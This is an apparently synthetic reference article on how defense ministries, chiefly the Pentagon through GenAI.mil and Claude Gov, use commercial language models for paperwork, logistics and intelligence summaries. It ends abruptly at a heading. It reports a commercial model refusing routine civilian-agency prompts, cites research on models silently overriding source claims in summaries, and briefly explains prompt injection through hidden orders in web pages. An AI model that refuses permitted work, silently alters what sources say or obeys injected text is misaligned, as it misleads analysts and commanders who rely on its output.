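# General-purpose language models in the administrative and planning work of defense ministries

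## What these models do in a defense ministry and what limits them

A general-purpose language model is a computer model trained to read and write text on any subject and sold for many uses. Examples include Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Defense ministries now give these models to large parts of their staff for paperwork, logistics, intelligence summaries and planning. Britain, France, Israel and China have such programs, but the best documented case is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The models come with limits that their developers designed for civilian customers, and much of the argument about military use is over who may loosen those limits and how far.

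A language model is trained on a vast body of text to produce answers that resemble a person's. This training does not guarantee that the answers are true, and models sometimes produce invented facts, a fault known as hallucination. A chatbot only returns text. If a clerk requests a parts order, it produces a draft that the clerk can check for errors before sending. An agent is the same kind of model connected to tools such as a stock database or an email account, so it can check the stock, fill in the order and submit it without fresh instructions at each step. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a case about the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, noted that a model's mistaken judgments carry more risk when it acts this way with little supervision. If an agent orders the wrong parts, they may be shipped before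 anyone notices the error.

### From personnel forms to attack

Much of a defense ministry's work resembles that of any large organization. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists the everyday tasks intended for Pentagon staff as summarizing policy documents, drafting procurement material, and producing internal reports and compliance checklists. Supply and maintenance are closer to the fighting forces but still involve a lot of reading. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that Oracle was using Meta's Llama model to pull together aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults sooner.

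Intelligence staff read and summarize reports on foreign forces. Planning staff prepare courses of action, the plans from which a commander chooses, and test them in wargames and simulations. In both jobs a model usually provides decision support, meaning it informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. Combat use, at the far end of the range, means a model takes part in a step that leads to a particular attack, such as finding, ranking or approving targets.

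Suppliers describe uses across much of this range. After discussing repair documents, Clegg described a version of Llama that the contractor Scale AI was fine-tuning, or training further on specialized material, to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation among Claude's uses at the Pentagon. One model can serve such different offices because it does each job by reading and writing text. A model that can calculate how much fuel a friendly battalion needs can do the same for an enemy battalion, and a planner may use the result to decide what to strike.

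### Why the network matters

The ministry's networks determine which models an employee can open, before any of the developer's limits apply. The Pentagon runs separate networks for different classification levels: NIPRNet for unclassified work, SIPRNet for material up to secret, and others above that. Unclassified material includes controlled unclassified information, which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard.

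The Pentagon's network agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), sorts data into numbered Impact Levels and approves outside computing services for each. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) defines the levels as follows.

| Impact Level | Information it covers | Usual way in for Pentagon staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified data of low sensitivity | The internet |
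| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | NIPRNet |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret | SIPRNet |

DISA approves individual services, not whole companies. At Level 6, the supplier must also run the service on infrastructure that is dedicated to government customers and separate from its other systems. DISA expects this version to be an exact or close copy of the commercial product, but somebody has to install it and keep it current, so a model available to the public may be missing from a secret network.

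For a time, classified and unclassified networks offered different models. Anthropic was the first leading developer to place its models on the government's classified networks, according to Amodei. GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's internal website for using commercial models on unclassified networks. In early 2026, staff could choose among Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT there, but not Claude, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil*. Claude was missing because Anthropic and the Pentagon had failed to agree on contract terms, although the model had held security authorization for Levels 4 and 5 since June 2025.

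### Three limits that come with the model

Developers carry out refusal training before delivery, teaching the model to decline requests they consider harmful. The resulting behavior is part of the model, so a customer cannot switch it off. A ministry that finds it too strict can ask for a variant adapted for government users. Anthropic built one, Claude Gov, using feedback from its government customers, and says the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Meta, by contrast, releases Llama's files for download, so anyone who has them can train the model further, as Scale AI did.

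A runtime filter is separate software that checks requests or answers while the model is in use and may block them. The developer, a cloud company or the ministry may operate the filter, and whoever does can adjust it without changing the model. On a classified network, the developer may have no access to the filter.

The usage policy is the developer's written rules on what customers may use a model for, and the contract makes it binding. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025), for example, prohibits customers from automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also covers customers who use its models through cloud providers and resellers. This matters for a ministry because the Pentagon used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and the rules applied to it through those partners' agreement to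 them.

### One request on its way through

Suppose an intelligence officer has thirty reports on an enemy brigade and wants a one-page summary of how much fuel and ammunition it has, which spare parts it is short of, and how long it can keep fighting. The reports are secret, so the officer may not paste them into GenAI.mil and has to use a model on SIPRNet, in this example Claude Gov.

Refusal training takes effect as the model composes its answer. An ordinary commercial model might refuse to work with the officer's reports because they carry classification markings, or because a question about an enemy's ammunition resembles preparation for violence. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude similarly refused some prompts from staff at a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic, its partners and the government arranged suitable access. Claude Gov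 is less likely to refuse to work with the reports. If it does refuse, neither the officer nor the officer's commander can retrain it, so they have to take the complaint to Anthropic.

The next limit is the runtime filter, which differs sharply between Claude Gov and the product sold to the public. In commercial Claude, Anthropic's safeguards monitor for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the corresponding software in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score and records it, but cannot block anything or alter the model's behavior, and that Anthropic cannot see the scores. The officer's request therefore passes the filter whatever its score. Google agreed in 2026 to modify its safety filters at the government's request, according to a Google DeepMind researcher quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google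 to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

The officer sees no sign of the usage policy on the screen. Whether the policy allows the summary depends on the wording that the supplier and the ministry have accepted. Under exceptions that Anthropic introduced in 2024, selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, including advance warning of military activities. A supply estimate fits that description well enough. A follow-up question about which fuel depot to hit first fits it poorly, because Anthropic kept its ban on the design or use of weapons at the time, but no software would have told the officer this. The court described the policy for Pentagon work as a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means or check by observing use directly. Any change to the wording is up to the company, its partners and the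 Pentagon's negotiators.

Refusal training is therefore the only one of the developer's limits on Claude Gov that can block the officer's summary. The usage policy still matters, but it depends on the people who agreed to it following it.

### From Project Maven to GenAI.mil

Some companies that now supply the Pentagon used to keep more distance from it. In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, at least a dozen resigned, and in June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that it would lapse the following March, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google then published a set of AI principles and said it would not support the use of AI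 for weaponized systems, but in the same statement it promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, healthcare and productivity tools.

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy had a broader prohibition, which covered "military and warfare" applications as well as weapons development. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the company removed the phrase that day without announcing it, but kept a rule against using its service to harm people or to develop or use weapons. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to pursue certain national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer whom The Intercept consulted, objected that the new wording replaced a clear prohibition with a requirement to comply with the law, though much of warfare is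 lawful. The change also left open whether OpenAI allowed uses in the middle of the range, such as logistics planning, since a plan causes harm only when someone acts on it. That October, OpenAI (2024) named logistics, translation and summarization as work it could support, subject to an internal review of each use.

Anthropic and Meta kept their general rules but made exceptions for governments. Anthropic's exceptions of June 2024 allowed foreign intelligence analysis but kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. In November 2024 Meta opened Llama to US defense agencies and their contractors, although SOFX noted that the model's acceptable use policy still prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. After such exceptions, a company's public policy no longer reliably showed what a ministry could do with its model. In October 2025 Axios'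 *Scoop* (2025) reported that Anthropic planned to let the Pentagon conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov, provided a human stayed involved. By January 2026 Anthropic had loosened its policy for Pentagon work to permit offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Google revised its AI principles in February 2025 and dropped its 2018 pledges not to use AI for weapons or surveillance (Fortune, 2025). The new text, in Google's *Responsible AI*, calls on companies and governments to create AI that "supports national security" and commits the company to weighing whether the benefits of particular work substantially outweigh the risks. Google now judges such work case by case, so employees no longer have an explicit ban to cite.

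Within months, on July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's contract dated from June. CDAO (2025) said the awards were for developing agents for a variety of mission areas, and the office's head mentioned warfighting tasks together with intelligence and business systems. The office was also supplying language models through existing Pentagon software, including Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google had left.

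These awards went to development work, and most employees still had no leading commercial model on their desktops. On December 9, 2025, the War Department (2025) opened GenAI.mil to all its military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. The site launched with a government version of Gemini approved for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5. The launch was so sudden that many employees at first thought the site was a hoax or a cybersecurity test. The department added Grok on December 22 and ChatGPT in February 2026. By then the site had 1.1 million users.

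Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the models would start with a workforce of 3 million and then move to higher classification levels (DefenseScoop, 2025). By May 2026 the Pentagon had approved AI from eight companies for networks at Level 6 and Level 7, although Breaking Defense (2026) noted that some of the companies were still finalizing the details of their agreements. Level 7 is a semi-official label that does not appear in DISA's rules.

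## Paperwork, contracting and logistics

Most documented uses of GenAI.mil are administrative. About a week after the site opened in December 2025, staff interviewed for DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* described using it for award nominations, emails, memorandums, performance reviews and written orders. Officials have since credited it with saving very large amounts of time. They have published much more about how many people use the site than about how well it does the work.

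### Who can log in and what they may enter

Employees log in to GenAI.mil with a common access card, the department's smart identity card, as Lopez (2025) explained at the launch in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*. The Marine Corps, which has published some of the most detailed rules, also requires a government-issued device.

The site looks much like a commercial chatbot. Users can type a question, upload a document, request a longer piece of research or return to an old conversation. For uploaded documents, the site uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds the passages relevant to the question and passes them to the model, so the model can base its answer on them and not on its training alone.

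Staff may enter controlled unclassified information but not classified information. The rule on personal data has changed over the year. A January order, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), excluded all personally identifiable information and protected health information. The Navy had the same ban, which Military Times still described as current when ChatGPT went live at the end of August.

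By late November the Marines had a looser rule. Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guide for Marines on a government site, lists 36 categories of personal data that they may now enter, including names, home addresses, Social Security numbers, biometrics, religious preference and information about children. The guide attributes the list to a data-handling authorization for the whole platform, which suggests that the other services have the same permission.

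The change matters because personnel work deals largely with personal data. Under the January rule, a clerk drafting an award citation had to remove the Marine's name and identity number before asking for help with the wording. The clerk can now leave them in. The new rule also permits "medical information" but still prohibits protected health information, such as medical records and insurance claims. A leave request that mentions an operation could plausibly count as either.

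The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* (2026), a July order, requires a privacy assessment and approval for each specific use of personal or health data, regardless of the platform's accreditation. It does not mention any exemption for GenAI.mil, so a Marine office probably still needs that approval before entering personnel files into a model.

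### Models and agents

Gemini was the only model available on the Pentagon's generative AI portal until August 31, 2026, when Grok and ChatGPT were added (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had announced Grok in December 2025 and ChatGPT in February 2026, but models undergo security testing before they launch. Some reports treated the announcements as launches. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, published in June, described both models as already available to the whole department. Claude is still unavailable because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

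Staff now choose a model for each task. A defense official quoted by Military Times considered Gemini useful for search and ChatGPT better suited to work with text. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, by Lopez of the Pentagon's own news service, suggests that staff can also use the different models to get a second and third opinion. Disagreement between models is an easy way to notice that something is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, since models trained on much of the same text can make the same mistake.

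Employees can also save a procedure and reuse it. Gemini has Agent Designer for this, Grok has "reusable playbooks", and ChatGPT has custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot with stored instructions and files. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of travel forms. Someone who fills in the same form every month could write the instructions once, attach the travel rules, and afterwards supply only the dates and destination.

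In April 2026 Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, said that staff had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). The Next Web reported that it took just under five weeks, and that typical uses included drafting after-action reports, analyzing operational data and reviewing images. By June there were hundreds of thousands of agents, according to the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2026).

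These totals are hard to interpret. The April figure is one agent for every twelve users, but some of those agents may be little more than saved instructions, and officials have not said how many are still in use. Each run also takes computing power, and in September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that the department did not have enough and needed to choose models of the right size for each job.

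### How many people use it

Officials have updated the number of GenAI.mil users every month or two. Reports disagree about what the number means, but the original wording mostly supports reading it as a running total, which includes anyone who tried the site once in December and never came back. In February 2026 a Pentagon official gave a figure of "1.1 million unique users" to date, quoted in DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. Glassman's figure in April was 1.2 million "discrete users". CDAO wrote on June 23 that over 1.6 million people "have used" the site. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported the next increase on July 2, and the figure was still about 1.7 million at the end of August.

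The figure of 1.5 million GenAI.mil users is probably a running total rather than a daily count, since it falls between the totals of 1.3 million in May and 1.6 million in late June. The Next Web reported it as 1.5 million daily users after Under Secretary Michael gave a talk at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. In the talk, Michael described one and a half million people as "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*.

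Michael's deputy, James Mazol, estimated in September that of the 1.7 million people who had used GenAI.mil, about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That is about a sixth of a workforce of 3 million.

The number of prompts supports the lower estimate. In May the Pentagon reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per user since the launch, or roughly two a week. Half a million people sending one prompt on each of the roughly 115 working days in that period would have produced the same total.

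On September 24, two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported another official's claim. That weekly count is higher than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the site. Mazol may have repeated an outdated total from the summer, or the two officials may have counted different things.

The starting figure of 80,000 is also questionable. Michael gave it as the number of AI users in December 2025, and The Next Web treated it as GenAI.mil's own user base at launch. Mazol used the same figure for the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025, when staff had only "homebrew" models built inside the department. On either date, it seems to refer to users of earlier tools. Use has grown since then, but the 80,000 and the 1.7 million do not measure the same thing.

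Some of the new users came to GenAI.mil because they were told to. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to log in and make it part of their work "immediately". The Navy Department made the site mandatory for this kind of work and gave its commands until April 30, 2026 to switch. Glassman said the workforce was encouraged, and also "pressurized", to use it.

### The chatbots it replaced

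The military had been using language models for more than two years when GenAI.mil opened. The Air Force had NIPRGPT, the Army had CamoGPT, and several services used the commercial product AskSage. DefenseScoop reported that some of these older tools, unlike GenAI.mil, could handle classified data. NIPRGPT could not, and the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ* also excluded personal, health and export-controlled technical data.

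The Air Force scheduled NIPRGPT to close on December 31, 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Army kept some of its existing models, and Marines may still use CamoGPT for approved purposes. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, was developing its own assistant, Ask Hamilton, although its members could reportedly access GenAI.mil too.

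Some experienced users considered the change a step backward. A defense official told DefenseScoop in December that people were "furious" because GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT. A senior Army official disagreed and called Gemini one of the best models the department had supplied, if not the best.

The sharpest technical disagreement with the Pentagon was over web search. In its launch announcement, the War Department said that linking Gemini to Google Search made its answers reliable and greatly reduced hallucinations. A defense official called the same feature "catastrophic for accuracy". With the older tools, a unit could have the model answer from its own collection of trusted documents, whereas Gemini drew on web material by default. Users could turn this off, but the official doubted that beginners would know the setting existed.

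Web pages are better sources for some tasks than for others. For a question about a company or a public event, a web page lets the user check the answer. A clerk applying a travel regulation needs the current version, and a passage from an outdated website can lead to a confident wrong answer. The Pentagon has since added GAMECHANGER, a more suitable source, to the site. This search tool covers more than 50,000 defense policy documents, and CDAO scheduled its move for June 26, 2026.

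Training has lagged behind access. The department offered free courses from the start, but staff told DefenseScoop in December that they had received no formal instruction. By the time of Michael's talk, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about one for every thirty users, and there was a waiting list.

Officials have not cited a representative survey of users. The December interviews, mostly with people who asked not to be named, show some of the range of users' experiences. An infantry corporal who drafted standard operating procedures for a whole company found that the model's output included points the corporal had missed. A reservist who asked for 60-day training plans got usable text that lacked doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop". A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the site until someone explained which tasks it was for.

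### Contracting, maintenance and supply

There is less evidence from these fields than the announcements suggest. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's work, who said that most military work is unclassified and that much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. This explains why suppliers expect to be useful there, but it is not evidence that they are.

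At least one Army contracting officer, with the 418th Contracting Support Brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, has used the tool. DefenseScoop published an Army photograph of the officer using it "to streamline contract support", but the photograph comes with no details of which documents the tool produced or how much time it saved. When the Pentagon announced Grok, it said acquisition staff could use it for market research, which means finding out who sells a product and on what terms before the government asks for bids.

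Most of the uses named for supply and maintenance are still prospective. Military Times reported that an OpenAI official listed reconciling supply and maintenance information and drafting transportation requirements as potential uses. Reconciling records suits a language model well. Suppose a maintenance log shows three trucks waiting for a fuel pump, but the supply record shows that the warehouse issued three pumps last week. The model can read both, match the entries despite different abbreviations, and list the trucks whose records conflict. A person then has to find out whether the pumps went missing or a mechanic forgot to update the log.

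In January the Marine Corps listed connecting GenAI.mil to Marine Corps data sources and other software as a future improvement, with no date, and the November guide still lists it as planned. Until then, a Marine supply clerk has to export records and upload them, so the model has only the records the clerk chose to include, as they stood that day. If the clerk leaves out a page, the model can wrongly report a part as missing.

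Errors also differ in their consequences and in how readily people notice them. A clumsy sentence in a performance review is easy to spot, but a stock number with one wrong digit looks as plausible as the correct one, and the mistake may surface only when the wrong part arrives. A model's good record with memos is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle parts orders.

### From 200 hours to five

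The best-known claim about savings also comes from Michael's talk at the Hudson Institute. Michael described an employee who loads all the papers for a yearly report to Congress into the model and has it draft the report, cutting the work from 200 hours of staff time to five.

Michael was giving a spoken illustration. In the remarks that DefenseScoop published, he did not name the report or the office, cite anyone who had timed the work, or say whether the five hours included checking. It is also unclear what the 200 hours covered. If they included gathering the papers and clearing the text with other offices, a model that only writes the draft could not have replaced all of them.

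Glassman had told a similar story in April. A team that had lost staff owed Congress a report, and Glassman told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best. About a week later, they returned with what they called their best report in five years. That is encouraging, but it is the team's opinion of its own work, and readers cannot tell from the turnaround time how many hours the team spent. Glassman also did not identify the report.

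The January order requires Marines to verify any output before official use and holds them accountable for what they produce with the tool. The November guide is stricter, requiring independent verification of "every fact, citation, and figure". A long report might contain 300 such items. If it took four minutes to find each source and compare it, checking them all would take 20 hours.

If Michael's five hours did not include checking time, the true total would be 25 hours and the saving would fall from 97.5% to 87.5%. The table also includes a slower check, at twelve minutes per item.

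| Hours of checking added | Total hours | Saving on 200 hours | Reports possible in 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 97.5% | 40 |
| 20 | 25 | 87.5% | 8 |
| 60 | 65 | 67.5% | 3 |

Even the slowest case would be a large improvement, so the claim holds even if staff check each report. The last column matters more for deciding how many people an office needs. A manager who plans on five hours per report expects 40 reports in the time one used to take. If each report also needs 20 hours of checking, the same staff can finish only eight in that time, and the other 32 arrive late or go out unchecked.

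The second outcome is a real risk in a department that is losing people. Glassman presented GenAI.mil partly as an answer to departures under a resignation program, and said "we lost some really, really good people". Experienced staff are also the most likely to notice when a figure in a draft looks wrong. The Next Web considered the danger in such work relatively low because a human reviewer can catch a misquoted statistic, but that is true only if the reviewer has time to check the source.

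Other official claims have the same weakness. CDAO has written that GenAI.mil cuts "many tasks from months to days" and that GAMECHANGER often shortens research from months to hours, without saying how anyone measured either. In February the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* cited 100% uptime as evidence of "proven reliability", but uptime doesn't measure whether the answers were right. The most specific figures the Pentagon has given Congress concern an exercise operations order, which is planning work.

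As of June 2026 the Pentagon had not disclosed error rates or any internal assessment of GenAI.mil's output quality, according to The Next Web. Glassman has said that there will not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with Microsoft Word. That is fair for the department as a whole, where thousands of small savings are hard to add up, but less convincing for a single annual report. Two teams could prepare the same report, one with the model and one without, and log every hour up to the final correction. A reviewer who did not know which team had used the model could then count the mistakes in each version.

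## Summarizing intelligence

Checking a summary of intelligence is harder than checking an annual report to Congress because the sources are often in a foreign language, some are meant to deceive, and the commander who reads the summary rarely sees the originals. Militaries that use language models for this work have published almost no measurements of how often the summaries are wrong, so most of the evidence on errors comes from experiments on civilian documents.

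### From a phone call to a paragraph

Suppose a signals unit records a phone call in Arabic. One man tells another that the trucks will probably leave on Thursday if the fuel arrives. The call goes through several steps before a commander reads about it, and an error made at one step usually remains through the later ones.

A model can work only with the intelligence that has been collected. If a unit intercepts a call in which a man plans a trip but misses a second call in which he cancels it, even a perfect summary of the first call will mislead.

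Software then turns the speech into text. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation by Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), reports that such software typically performs best in English. OpenAI has acknowledged that its speech model Whisper can make up text, including violent rhetoric. This fault is especially harmful in intelligence work because analysts search for violent phrases.

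Translation adds errors of its own. When a word has two meanings, a human linguist can choose one and note the doubt. Machine translation usually returns one fluent sentence, and a reader who doesn't know the original language cannot tell that the word was ambiguous.

An analyst might ask for everything about truck movements in a particular week, and search software would pick the passages for the model to read. The search may miss a conversation in which a speaker used a code word for the trucks. The model cannot summarize a passage it never received, and nothing in the summary shows that the passage is missing.

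When the model then condenses what it has, it may write that the trucks will leave on Thursday, dropping both "probably" and the condition about fuel. It may also add a number of trucks that nobody mentioned. A reader can find the invented number by checking each claim in the summary against the transcript. To find an omission, the reader has to read the whole transcript and look for what the summary left out.

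Finally, the summary reaches an analyst, who can check it against the recording but might not. In the Israeli military's files, an intercepted call appears with its time and the names and numbers of the people on it, but listening to the audio or reading a translated transcript takes an extra step. People tend to accept a machine's output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias, and extra steps make checking less likely.

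An adversary can manipulate a language model's summaries by planting documents. The model receives its instructions and its source documents as one stream of text, so it may follow an order hidden in a web page, such as one to describe a port as closed. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A simpler method is to publish one false story on fifty websites, so that a search returns what look like fifty separate sources. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will flood the information environment with disinformation and noise, and argues that secret human sources will matter more as a result.

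### What analysts have to show

Written rules at US intelligence agencies address most of these faults. The main one is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The standards date from 2007, and the director last reapproved them in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

The directive requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including possible deception, and to keep reported information distinct from their own assumptions and judgments. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgment depends on one. GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* reported that ODNI has also issued a sourcing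 standard for publicly available information. A model can easily produce numbered endnotes, but a note is useful only if the cited report supports the sentence, and a reader has to open the report to check that.

Directive 203 also gives each expression of likelihood a numerical range. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. A model that uses "likely" and "very likely" interchangeably therefore changes the estimate.

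A summary can also change the odds while keeping the original words. Suppose one report judges that the fuel is likely to arrive, and another judges that the trucks are likely to leave if it does. If "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, the chance that both happen is the product of the two probabilities, which is between 30% and 64%. Most of that range is below 55%, so a summary saying that the trucks will "likely refuel and leave" probably overstates the probability.

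The directive separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the basis for that judgment. An analyst can consider an attack unlikely but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on a single source. The directive prohibits putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A study from the National Intelligence University found that when assessments did this, senior officials' questions showed confusion.

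A model that shortens "An attack is unlikely" and "We have low confidence in this judgment" tends to merge them, although the US analytic standard ICD 203 forbids stating likelihood and confidence level in the same sentence. A simple program could flag the merged sentence, so this is one of the few errors that staff can catch without reading the source. The same program would miss a dropped condition or a wrong translation.

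The directive covers analytic products from intelligence agencies. It may not cover a digest that a staff officer prepares for a commander, even if the commander relies on the digest just as heavily.

### Marines in the Pacific

The 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, a crisis response force, spent much of 2024 deployed to the Pacific. In DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific* (February 2025), Maj. Victor Castro, a communications officer, said the unit used a model to summarize situation reports and similar material. He said it had generative AI tools on both its unclassified and classified systems.

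The other use drew on open sources. A tool from the company Vannevar Labs filtered foreign media for mentions of the unit and summarized them. Capt. Kristin Enzenauer, a space operations officer, said the staff presented the results to commanders "probably biweekly".

Neither officer gave a figure for accuracy or time saved. Two months earlier, Lt. Gen. Melvin Carter, the Marine Corps' deputy commandant for information, had written that such systems could improve the accuracy of decisions. That claim cannot be tested from the unit's account, because nobody reported comparing the summaries with the originals. But staff found the tools useful enough to give the results to commanders.

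Summaries of situation reports also need more checking than the media digest. If the digest misses one newspaper article, commanders have a slightly incomplete picture of the unit's reputation. A situation report may include a ship's location or details of failed equipment, and the staff may act on a wrong summary the same day.

### Israeli intercepts

The Israeli military has used commercial models on a much larger scale. Mednick and colleagues reviewed internal company information and found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. This figure measures how much the military used the services, not how well they worked.

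According to an Israeli intelligence officer, the military uses Microsoft's Azure cloud to compile phone calls, texts and audio messages from mass surveillance, which it transcribes and translates. The officer used Azure to find conversations between two people within a 50-page document. Azure can also find conversations in which people give each other directions. The military can compare those directions with its own systems to pinpoint locations, so an error in the text can end up in a target list.

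Microsoft confirmed part of this account, saying it had supplied the Israeli military with AI services including language translation, according to The Boston Globe's *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*. It later withdrew some services from one Israeli unit. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the military, which bought access to its models through Azure. The usage data show heavy use of transcription tools and OpenAI models but do not identify the models, so they do not establish that text fabricated by Whisper entered any Israeli file.

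The Israeli military says a person who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, but one intelligence officer reported seeing targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. This single account gives no error rate and doesn't establish whether somebody skipped the check or made it and missed the error. More linguists would help if checks were being skipped, but might do little if the people checking were missing errors.

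The military told the Associated Press that its AI tools make intelligence work more accurate, but it declined to answer detailed questions about the commercial products.

Arabic dialects are a known weak point. Al-Quds (2025), relaying another newspaper's report, described an Israeli chatbot that analyzed reactions across the Arab world after Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in September 2024. It could tell Lebanese dialects apart, which helped officials judge whether the public wanted a counterstrike. But two officers said it sometimes failed to recognize modern slang and words taken from English, and another said officers who knew the dialects had to review and correct its work. Such reviews take up the time of people with dialect skills, whom the tool was meant to help cover more material.

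China is harder to compare. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, notes that Chinese sources often use only the term "large model", which also covers systems that do not generate text.

### Experiments on civilian documents

Researchers have measured summary errors more closely outside the military. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested three models by having each summarize 200 clinical trials for three audiences, for a total of 1,800 summaries. Unsupported claims were the main failure for all three models. Connecting the models to a database of medical knowledge raised the average faithfulness score by 0.013, a statistically significant but very small gain. Adding a trusted database may therefore not solve the problem for a ministry.

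Trial records, like intelligence reports, are dense and contain qualifications that a careless summary can lose. But the people who file trial records are not usually trying to deceive the reader, so the experiment probably leaves out one of the hardest parts of intelligence work.

Human summaries contain errors too, but they scored higher than models' summaries for factual consistency in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which checked whether a credible source elsewhere could support material absent from the source document. People more often added background on purpose, while models more often made things up. Earlier studies had reported that models were more consistent, typically because the researchers counted all added material as hallucination.

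An intelligence officer can also add useful background, such as the fact that a brigade always refuels before an exercise. Directive 203 requires the officer to make clear which parts came from the report and which from the officer's own judgment. The stricter way of counting is therefore reasonable for unmarked additions, even true ones.

Models can also change a document's claims when those claims conflict with what the models learned in training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) concludes that alignment training, the broader process of shaping a model's behavior that includes refusal training, leads models to override the source without telling the reader. The researchers asked models to summarize a document in one sentence and had a judge compare the summary with a claim in the document. The main experiment covered 19 models, and the researchers also tested larger commercial ones, including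 GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

An intelligence analyst needs to know what a document claims, especially if the claim is false. If a foreign ministry denies that its troops crossed a border, the denial is itself intelligence. A summary that silently replaces the denial with the accepted version of events hides what the ministry wanted people to believe.

Tests of how AI assistants handle news are relevant to work like the Marines' media digest. The European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated, according to the data site Voronoi. The tests used older models in 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to today's error rate. Tests across languages are still worth repeating, because a digest of foreign media depends on how well models work in different languages.

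None of these experiments tested whether an intelligence analyst would notice the mistakes. A unit could find out by inserting known errors into practice summaries and counting how many its analysts catch in the time they normally have.

### How often models guess

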